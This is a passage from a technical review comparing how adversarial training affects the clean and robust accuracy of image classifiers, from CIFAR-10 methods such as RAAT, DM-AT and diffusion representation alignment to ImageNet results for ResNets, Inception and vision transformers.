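Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread. In train mode it calculates these from the current batch, and in eval mode it uses running averages from earlier batches. Published adversarial training code differed in which mode it used for the attack that creates the training images. The TRADES code used eval mode, while Rice and colleagues used train mode.

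Eval mode gave higher clean accuracy in all six architectures that Pang and colleagues tested, with gains ranging from 0.89 points in DPN26 to 1.91 points in SENet-18. In WRN-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 87.38%, while AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.19% to 51.93%. The largest change in AutoAttack accuracy across the six was a loss of 0.34 points, which is within the noise. Train mode may lower clean accuracy because each attack step feeds the statistics of perturbed images into the running averages that the network later uses on clean images.

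This change recovered about one percentage point of clean accuracy with almost no downside. Two papers with the same network, loss and budget could therefore report drops that differ by a point because of a single line of code.

### Weaker attacks during training

Weakening the training attack can also raise clean accuracy. One method from 2020 stops the PGD steps soon after the network misclassifies the image, instead of running all ten, and allows a few extra steps later in training. Pang and colleagues tried three schedules for these extra steps on the ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose by 3.15 to 4.04 points, and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.91 to 2.55 points.

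Under PGD, robustness fell by less than a point in all three cases. An evaluation that used only PGD would have made the method appear to raise clean accuracy by up to 4 points with almost no loss of robustness, but AutoAttack showed a larger loss.

Larger batches and the Adam optimiser had a similar effect. With a batch size of 512 and an unchanged learning rate, the ResNet-18 gained 0.88 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.89 points under PGD, while the WRN-34-10 gained 0.22 and lost 6.43. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size avoided most of the loss under PGD. The WRN-34-10 then had 86.47% clean accuracy and 55.49% under PGD, compared with 86.07% and 56.60% at the default batch size of 128.

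*Robust Alignment* weakens the attack more selectively. Wang and colleagues identified boundary samples, which are training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255). In a trial with a ResNet-18, lowering the perturbation for these images alone improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. When they did the same for all the other correctly classified images, the network lost much of its robustness. Training on fully attacked boundary samples apparently taught the network little about resisting attacks and made ordinary images harder to classify.

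The full method, RAAT, keeps the reduced perturbation for boundary samples and adds a second term to the loss. For each training image, it makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies into one image. The added term grows with the difference between the network's prediction for this image and the blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's response change gradually with the input, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

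| Network | Method | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES, weight 6 | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WRN-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES, weight 6 | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WRN-28-10 | RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |

All figures are averages of three runs. In the ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy by 0.77 points and robust accuracy by 1.20 points compared with PGD training. Wang and colleagues also tested RAAT's two parts separately, and each improved both clean and robust accuracy. In the wider WRN-28-10, RAAT raised robust accuracy by 0.80 points over PGD training, but clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. RAAT matched the robust accuracy of TRADES in that network, with 2.19 points more clean accuracy.

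A variant of ReBAT, a strong method from 2023, raised the clean accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 82.09% to 82.76% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are useful for networks trained only on the original 50,000 images, but small compared with the gains from adding generated images.

### Generated images and longer training

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then create new ones from pure noise. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2023) used one to produce millions of labelled images in the style of CIFAR-10. Their diffusion model needed no real images beyond the usual training set. They trained the classifier on batches of 80% generated and 20% real images, using the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, mild label smoothing and weight averaging.

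Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this recipe DM-AT and list its results at several scales:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
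| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The TRADES-trained WRN-28-10 in *Robust Alignment* had 85.35% clean accuracy without generated images. The smallest DM-AT run was 5.77 points higher. Not all of this gain is due to the images, because the DM-AT run was also several times longer and included weight averaging. The longer schedule by itself probably explains little of the gain, though, since doubling the training time with the same million images added only 0.31 points. Between the second and third rows, the number of images and the number of epochs both increased, and clean accuracy rose by another 1.01 points.

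A cleaner test of the images comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, whereas a residual network such as a WRN scans the image with small filters. Wu and colleagues used a ViT-B/2, a base-sized model with patches of 2 by 2 pixels. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images and kept everything else the same:

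| Share of generated images | Clean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% |
| 10% | 88.89% |
| 50% | 93.28% |
| 80% | 94.17% |
| 90% | 94.40% |
| 100% | 94.41% |

Adding generated images raised clean accuracy by up to 17.25 points, and more than two thirds of that gain came from the first 10% of those images. Robust accuracy also rose, so the gain did not come from weaker protection. The networks were transformers, which overfit badly on small datasets, so the gain is probably much larger than it would be for a WRN. The network trained only on generated images was as accurate on real test images as any of the others.

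Generated images also made early stopping less important. The 2023 recipe still held out 1,024 images to select a checkpoint, but Wu and colleagues trained on the whole training set and used the final weights.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) built on DM-AT with more computation. Its WRN-94-16 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench, which are 0.43 and 3.02 points higher than the 2023 WRN-70-16. The two models differ in more than one respect, so this is not an ablation, but the extra computation evidently improved robustness more than clean accuracy.

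### Vision transformers and a lower weight on robustness

Wu and colleagues kept most of the 2023 recipe and changed the network. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, their ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The WRN-70-16 reached 93.25% and 70.69% with the same number of images and epochs, although it has three times as many parameters and uses nearly twice as much computation per image.

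The transformer's advantage in clean accuracy seems to come more from its training settings than from its architecture. Wu and colleagues lowered the TRADES weight on robustness from 5 to 3 and raised label smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4. In their ablations, a ViT-B/2 with the older values of both settings had 93.03% clean accuracy, slightly less than the WRN-70-16, and 71.07% robust accuracy. Raising the smoothing then added 0.36 points of clean accuracy, and lowering the weight added another 0.96. A lower weight might well have raised the WRN-70-16's clean accuracy too, although the 2023 experiments found that WRNs were most robust with a weight of 5.

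The results for different weights, all with a label smoothing of 0.4, were:

| TRADES weight on robustness | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% |

In the 2019 sweep with a ResNet-18, lowering the weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 3.50 points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 2.42 points. Here the same change raised clean accuracy by 1.82 points without lowering robust accuracy. The trade-off must return at some lower weight, since a weight of zero amounts to normal training, but this sweep did not test weights low enough to find it.

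Wu and colleagues chose a weight of 3 for their main results because it had the highest robust accuracy. It beat a weight of 2 by 0.09 points, far too little to distinguish from noise, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points. The published 94.35% therefore understates the clean accuracy this network could reach at the same level of robustness.

More computation helped both measures:

| Network | Epochs | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) |
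|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the epochs added 0.57 points of clean accuracy to the ViT-B/2, somewhat more than switching to the larger ViT-L/2 did. The best result, 95.76%, came from combining the larger network with five times as many epochs. This exceeds the 95.2% clean accuracy of the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained normally in 2017. Adversarial training may still reduce clean accuracy, because a ViT-L/2 trained normally on the same images for as long could be more accurate.

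The choice of optimiser strongly affected the transformer but barely affected the WRN. The ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WRNs, compared with 94.35% with the Lion optimiser. In a WRN-28-10, the same switch changed clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.47% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%. Earlier attempts to train robust transformers on CIFAR-10 had failed to match WRNs. Either an unsuitable optimiser or too few images could be enough to cause such a failure.

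### Diffusion representation alignment

DM-AT uses a diffusion model only as a source of images, while Huang and colleagues also used its internal representations. A diffusion model has to represent what a picture contains to remove noise from it, and these representations are fairly stable under small perturbations. A simple classifier trained on them was more robust to small attacks than a normally trained network, but still much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

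Their method, diffusion representation alignment, adds one term to the training loss:

> total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · sim( P(features of the attacked image), diffusion features )

The classifier processes the attacked image, and a small extra network P converts its internal features to the diffusion model's format. The diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, processes the original image with a little random noise added. The function sim is the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists of numbers, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The term therefore trains the classifier to represent an attacked cat much as the diffusion model represents the unattacked one. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. They discard P and the diffusion model after training, so classifying an image takes no extra time. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 4% longer.

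| Network | Generated images | Clean without → with | Change | Robust without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | +4.56 | 55.27% → 57.71% | +2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | +1.20 | 63.35% → 64.09% | +0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | +0.73 | 67.31% → 67.86% | +0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% → 93.26% | +1.05 | 66.41% → 67.68% | +1.27 |
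| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | +0.78 | 71.31% → 72.03% | +0.72 |

Alignment raised both accuracies in every row, with the same number of training epochs with and without it. The figures with alignment are averages of three runs, whereas many of the baselines are single published results or released models. Gains of 0.7 points could partly reflect differences in how the two groups trained, but chance is unlikely to explain all the gains, since every row improved.

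The 4.56-point gain without generated images is the largest clean-accuracy gain among the changes that also raised robustness and did not alter the training images. Two competing methods improved the same WRN-34-10 less. ADR raised clean accuracy to 86.11%, with robust accuracy at 55.26%, and IKL reached 85.31% and 57.15%. When Huang and colleagues skipped the alignment and adversarially trained the diffusion model's own encoder as a classifier, they got 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy.

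The benefit of diffusion features for WRNs shrank as the number of generated images grew, presumably because the images already carry part of what the diffusion model has learned. The source of the features also mattered. When Huang and colleagues used a million generated images and replaced the diffusion features with those of an ordinary classifier trained on equally noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of plain DM-AT. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator not specifically trained on CIFAR-10, still helped a little, giving 91.59% clean and 63.60% robust accuracy.

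For the ViT-B/2 with 50 million images, alignment raised clean accuracy by about as much as lowering an existing setting, the TRADES weight, from 3 to 2 had done in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The aligned network had 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy, and the network with the lower weight had 95.21% and 71.22%. Alignment may therefore give slightly more robustness than the lower weight at about the same clean accuracy.

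## Paired results for convolutional networks on ImageNet, 2016 to 2020

By 2020, adversarial training at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by about 12 points. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture had lost 8.22 points at twice that budget. Smaller ImageNet networks lost more and wider ones lost less. Few groups published such comparisons, because multi-step training on ImageNet needed far more computing power than most had. These figures cover only convolutional networks, and newer training recipes have since raised the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50.

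### Single-step training on Inception v3

The first large experiment made robustness on ImageNet look almost free. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on batches of 32 images, 16 of them altered. Each alteration was a single gradient step towards the class that the network considered least likely. The size of the step varied at random from image to image, up to 16 brightness levels, and about half of the steps were smaller than 5. The loss gave the altered images a lower weight λ:

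> loss = (sum of losses on 16 clean images + λ · sum of losses on 16 altered images) / (16 + 16λ)

With λ = 0.3, the adversarial images carried only 23% of the total weight, whereas the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues a year later gave all the weight to adversarial images.

| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class, ε = 4/255 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
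| Several steps towards the least likely class, ε = 4/255 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Several steps away from the true class, ε = 4/255 | 28.1% | 25.2% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, and by 0.6 points in a deeper version of the network, from 78.7% to 78.1%. Accuracy under the one-step attack nearly tripled, but the multi-step attacks were about as effective as before, and one of them did slightly more damage to the adversarially trained network than to the normally trained one.

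The small loss of clean accuracy and the weak protection have the same cause. A one-step attack calculates the gradient at the original image and moves straight to the edge of the budget, as if the loss changed at a constant rate. To withstand it, a network only has to classify the resulting image correctly, which is easier than becoming stable across the whole permitted range. A multi-step attack recalculates the gradient after each small move, so it can find the errors that remain.

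Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM, which uses the true label to compute its step, became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking, and concluded that the alteration was so predictable that the network had learned to recognise the label from it. Stepping towards the least likely class avoids this because the attack never uses the true label, but it did not make the network resistant to multi-step attacks.

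They also tried training on multi-step examples, but clean accuracy fell significantly and the network gained no robustness. They thought that gaining it might require much larger models. They advised that adversarial training gave the best security of any known defence for a small loss of accuracy, but this was true only for one-step attacks.

### A larger budget and a targeted attack

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) got multi-step adversarial training to work on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-152 entirely on images perturbed by 30 steps of PGD. Each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels, four times the later standard. Training took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

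The attack was weaker than its 16/255 budget suggests because it was targeted. For each image, it picked one of the other classes at random and tried to make the network predict that class. Making the network label a beagle as a teapot is harder than causing just any error, which is all an untargeted attack needs to do, and ImageNet has many other dog breeds that a beagle can be mistaken for. Results at 16/255 with random targets therefore can't be compared with untargeted results at 4/255 by budget alone.

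| Network | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Drop | Robust, 10 steps | Robust, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% | 16.59 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 79.08% | 65.30% | 13.78 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The second network has four extra blocks. Xie and colleagues had noticed that a small pixel perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, until the network's internal feature maps respond strongly to irrelevant parts of the picture. For every position in a feature map, each block computes a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. It then applies a learned rescaling to the result and adds it to the original values.

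The blocks added 2.98 points of clean accuracy under adversarial training and also raised robust accuracy. Under normal training they added only 0.17 points, which Xie and colleagues considered insignificant. A change of architecture can therefore reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training even when it barely changes the accuracy of a normally trained network. Most researchers chose architectures by their ImageNet accuracy under normal training, a method that would have missed this one.

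### Where the figure of 15% comes from

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) cites a drop of "about 15%" on ImageNet from the denoising paper, which has the same first author. The 2019 paper introduced AdvProp, a way of using adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy. The two drops in the denoising paper are 16.59 and 13.78 percentage points, with a mean of 15.2, so the "about 15%" is presumably a rounded summary of both. It is also in percentage points. As a share of baseline accuracy, the losses were 21% and 17%.

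The figure is for a ResNet-152 trained against targeted attacks at 16/255, not for the usual budget. The same sentence gives about 10% for CIFAR-10 and cites Mądry and colleagues, whose two networks lost 7.9 and 13.3 points of clean accuracy.

The AdvProp paper also reports much smaller drops from its own experiments. Clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2% when Xie and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B3 only on images perturbed by five steps of PGD at 4/255. Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for a ResNet-200. The paper tests robustness on corrupted, stylised and naturally difficult photographs but not under PGD, so it is unclear how much robust accuracy any of these networks gained. The EfficientNet-B3's loss of 3.5 points would be remarkably small if the network withstood strong attacks at 4/255.

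### Free adversarial training

Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass, so training with the 30 steps used in the denoising experiments took about 31 times as much computation as normal training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, eliminated the extra passes by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the pixels. Computing the pixel gradient in the same pass as the weight gradient takes almost no additional computation.

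A single pass moves the perturbation only once, which would make the attack weak, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. After each pass, it updates the weights and moves the perturbation by a step of size ε, clipped to the budget. The next batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one. To keep the total computation equal to that of normal training, the method divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 4, a 92-epoch run goes through the dataset only 23 times.

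Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way in about two days on four GPUs. At a budget of 2/255, the number of repeats had a large effect:

| Training | Clean | Drop | Robust (PGD, 100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.04% | – | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.21% | 4.83 | 36.25% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.45% | 11.59 | 43.40% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.64% | 15.40 | 41.89% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.12% | 17.92 | 40.00% |

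Increasing the number of repeats from two to four lowered clean accuracy by 6.76 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.15 points. Beyond four, both accuracies fell. Shafahi and colleagues found that repeating batches lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without adversarial training. Part of the drop in the table therefore comes from repeating batches and would not occur with ordinary PGD training.

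At 4/255, a ResNet-50 with free training (m = 4) reached 60.21% clean accuracy, a drop of 15.83 points, and 31.82% robust accuracy. With two-step PGD training, the same network reached 64.13% clean accuracy, a drop of 11.90 points, and 36.32% robust accuracy. Free training lost 3.93 more points of clean accuracy and was less robust, but it took 50 hours instead of 174. A ResNet-152 with free training roughly matched the PGD-trained ResNet-50, with 64.45% clean and 35.99% robust accuracy, and still took less time to train.

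### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM, the one-step attack that had failed in 2016, and changed its starting point from the original image to a random point within the budget. Their version then takes one step of size 1.25ε and clips the result to the budget. With a budget of 4, a colour value of 100 might start at 102, move up by 5 to 107 and be clipped to 104. If it started at 97, it would move to 102 and need no clipping.

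Wong and colleagues think this variety is what matters. FGSM from the original image changes each value by 0 or by exactly ε, so the network never trains on anything in between. They also found that one-step training could fail suddenly, with accuracy under PGD falling to 0% on the training images, and named this catastrophic overfitting. A step of twice the budget, which pushes every value to the edge of the range, caused it even from a random start. Clean accuracy stays high when this happens, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the failure.

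Each fast update costs about as much as two normal ones. Most of the saving came from shorter training. Wong and colleagues borrowed techniques from a competition for training networks quickly, including a learning rate that rises and then falls, lower numerical precision, and small images at the start of training. These cut an ImageNet run to 15 epochs and 12 hours on four consumer GPUs. They also reran free training on the same machine:

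| Method (ResNet-50) | ε | Clean | Robust (PGD, 10 restarts) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The two methods were about equally robust, but fast training had lower clean accuracy, by 3.47 points at the smaller budget and 4.97 at the larger one. The paper's headline results are for robust accuracy and time, where fast training loses almost nothing.

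The fast network at 4/255 has a clean accuracy 20.6 points lower than the normally trained ResNet-50 of Shafahi and colleagues. This gap overstates the effect of adversarial training because the baseline had a much longer training schedule. A fairer baseline would be a ResNet-50 trained normally for 15 epochs, which would probably be less accurate than Shafahi and colleagues' network.

On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training (m = 8) lowered a wide network's clean accuracy from 95.01% to 85.96% and gave it 46.33% robust accuracy. A PreActResNet-18 trained with fast adversarial training reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% robust accuracy.

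### Networks trained with a single recipe

The best paired evidence from this period comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained many robust networks to study transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is the starting point for another task. They trained every network from scratch for 90 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and learning rates, and changed only the architecture and the perturbation budget. A budget of zero is normal training. They used three attack steps for all nonzero budgets.

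| Network | Clean at ε = 0 | Drop at 0.5/255 | Drop at 1/255 | Drop at 2/255 | Drop at 4/255 | Drop at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 3.66 | 6.33 | 10.16 | 17.30 | 27.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 2.07 | 3.75 | 6.70 | 11.94 | 21.27 |
| WRN-50-2 | 76.97% | 1.15 | 2.32 | 4.62 | 8.56 | 16.15 |

WRN-50-2 is a ResNet-50 with layers twice as wide. The extra width raised clean accuracy by 1.17 points under normal training and by 4.55 points under adversarial training at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Each doubling of the perturbation budget multiplied the drop in clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 2, so the size of the drop reported on ImageNet depends largely on the choice of 4/255 as the standard budget.

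At an ℓ2 budget of 3, a ResNet-50 lost 12.97 points of clean accuracy and a version four times as wide lost 8.24. DenseNet-161, one of the more accurate networks, lost 11.25 points, while ShuffleNet and MNASNet, two small networks designed for phones, lost 21.38 and 19.94. Networks with low baseline accuracy generally lost the most. At the smallest budgets, up to 0.05, the ResNet-50's accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points of the baseline.

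Robust networks can transfer better to another dataset despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues froze each ResNet-50 and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10. The normally trained network reached 78.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 93.35%.

RobustBench lists the three 4/255 networks at 52.92%, 64.02% and 68.46% clean accuracy, compared with 52.49%, 63.86% and 68.41% in the paper. These differences are well within the sampling noise of the 5,000-image subset that Croce and colleagues use. The leaderboard also lists the ImageNet ResNet-50 from MIT's *robustness* library at 62.56%, which is 13.96 points below the leaderboard's normally trained ResNet-50 (76.52%). Salman's ResNet-50 is 12.50 points below that same network, a drop half a point larger than against its own baseline.

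### Which ImageNet results can be compared

The robust accuracies in the table come from different attacks. The attack on Inception v3 is the multi-step one towards the least likely class, at 16/255, and the attack on the ResNet-152s is 2,000 steps of targeted PGD. The figures from Shafahi and colleagues are for 100 steps of untargeted PGD, and the figure for Salman's ResNet-50 is from AutoAttack on RobustBench.

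| Study | Network | ε in training | Attack in training | Baseline clean | Robust model's clean | Drop | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | Up to 16/255 | One step, targeted, half of each batch | 78.4% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Deeper Inception v3 | Up to 16/255 | One step, targeted, half of each batch | 78.7% | 78.1% | 0.6 | – |
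| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | ResNet-152 | 16/255 | PGD, 30 steps, targeted | 78.91% | 62.32% | 16.59 | 39.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | ResNet-152 with denoising | 16/255 | PGD, 30 steps, targeted | 79.08% | 65.30% | 13.78 | 42.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, 2019 | EfficientNet-B3 | 4/255 | PGD, 5 steps | 81.7% | 78.2% | 3.5 | – |
| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 76.04% | 64.45% | 11.59 | 43.40% |
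| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 76.04% | 60.21% | 15.83 | 31.82% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | PGD, 2 steps | 76.04% | 64.13% | 11.90 | 36.32% |
| MIT library | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | PGD | 76.52% (RobustBench) | 62.56% | 13.96 | – |
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 4/255 | PGD, 3 steps | 69.79% | 52.49% | 17.30 | – |
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | PGD, 3 steps | 75.80% | 63.86% | 11.94 | 34.96% |
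| Salman and colleagues | WRN-50-2 | 4/255 | PGD, 3 steps | 76.97% | 68.41% | 8.56 | – |

Salman's three rows can be compared with one another, and the differences between them come from the network. The two rows from Shafahi and colleagues at 4/255 have the same network and baseline, so the difference between them comes from the training method. The PGD-trained ResNet-50s can also reasonably be compared across the two studies. The groups worked separately and used slightly different attacks, yet their drops are 11.90 and 11.94 points, so 12 points is a fairly solid estimate for this network with the recipes of the time. The library's ResNet-50 can be compared with these two, though its baseline comes from the leaderboard.

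The Inception rows measure the drop in clean accuracy from a defence that multi-step attacks defeat, while the ResNet-152 rows involve a different attack at a different budget, so each set can be compared only within its own study. The EfficientNet row might be the most interesting in the table if its robust accuracy were known. Without that figure, its small drop in clean accuracy could mean either a better network or a less robust one.

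## Transformers and modern convolutional networks on ImageNet since 2021

The highest clean accuracy among ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 rose substantially after 2020. Salman's ResNet-50 had 63.86%, and by 2024 a very large vision transformer had 83.9%. Part of this rise came from networks that are also more accurate under normal training, so the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank by much less. In the best paired comparison, ViT-B/16, a base-sized transformer, lost 5.76 points, about half of the 12 points that the ResNet-50 lost. The losses for most of the stronger networks are uncertain because they have no normally trained counterpart from the same study.

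### A ResNet-50 and a small transformer

Early papers concluded that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that those papers had compared networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. They compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. After 100 epochs of normal training on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 reached 76.9% accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%.

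Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both networks against one-step PGD at 4/255, but had to use different optimisers and data augmentation. The ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent without strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with three strong augmentations: mixup, RandAugment (random distortions such as rotation) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). The ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. DeiT-S could be trained with the ResNet-50's recipe, but its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with its own.

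Adversarially training DeiT-S with its own recipe initially gave only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD, apparently because images that were both heavily augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. Starting with weak augmentation and strengthening it over the first ten epochs raised robust accuracy to about 44%.

| Network | Activation | Clean | Drop | Robust (PGD, 100 steps) | Robust (AutoAttack) |
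|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 10.1 | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 9.5 | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 10.3 | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With the same activation function, the two architectures were equally robust and lost similar amounts of clean accuracy. The GELU network's drop is approximate because it is measured against the normally trained ResNet-50 with ReLU.

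On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with GELU raised AutoAttack accuracy by 9.10 points and clean accuracy by 0.61 points. GELU had lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so results about the training recipe from one dataset may not hold on the other.

The ReLU network's drop of 10.1 points is smaller than the 11.94 points of Salman's ResNet-50, but its robust accuracy is 8.55 points lower. The GELU network is the better comparison because it is about as robust as Salman's, and its clean accuracy is 3.52 points higher.

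### How much augmentation a transformer needs

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, and Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, looked for adversarial training recipes that suited transformers. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the usual recipe for normal training, which uses strong augmentation, worked well enough for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but poorly for XCiT-S, a small transformer. They recommended weak augmentation instead, and warned that anyone who reused the usual recipe would wrongly conclude that transformers were unsuited to adversarial training. Their highest robust accuracy on ImageNet was 47.60%.

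Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, got a better result with strong augmentation. They trained a ViT-B/16 (86 million parameters, 16×16-pixel patches) from random weights for 300 epochs, using two-step PGD, RandAugment, mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and weight averaging. The network reached 76.88% clean accuracy, and 54.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack. With normal training, the same network reached 82.64% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.76 points.

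Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that large transformers still benefit from strong augmentation during adversarial training. Small transformers may need less, which would explain why the two studies disagree. However, the networks also differed in architecture, so neither comparison isolates the effect of augmentation.

The ViT-B/16 pair also shows how much the drop depends on the test images:

| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training | Difference |
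|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 82.64% | 76.88% | −5.76 |
| Same images with reassessed labels | 87.33% | 83.91% | −3.42 |
| New test set (ImageNet-V2) | 71.42% | 64.81% | −6.61 |
| Corrupted images | 64.45% | 55.44% | −9.01 |
| Difficult natural images (ImageNet-A) | 28.03% | 12.35% | −15.68 |
| Sketches | 34.43% | 40.11% | +5.68 |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 47.94% | 55.76% | +7.82 |

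The drop is only 3.42 points with the reassessed labels, which can allow more than one correct answer for a photograph that shows several objects. Some of the extra errors under the original labels are therefore arguably correct answers. On ImageNet-V2, which Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the drop is 0.85 points larger than on the standard set. This agrees with their finding that new images widen the differences between classifiers, although a gap this small could be noise.

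The adversarially trained network recognised sketches and artistic renditions better than the normally trained one, probably because it relies more on shape and less on fine texture, which drawings lack. On ImageNet-A, however, it was less than half as accurate as the normally trained network.

### ConvNeXt and Swin

Two groups trained larger and more modern architectures in 2023. One of them, Liu, Dong and colleagues, used ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that relates image patches within local windows (*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*). Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the large versions were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, strong augmentation and three-step PGD.

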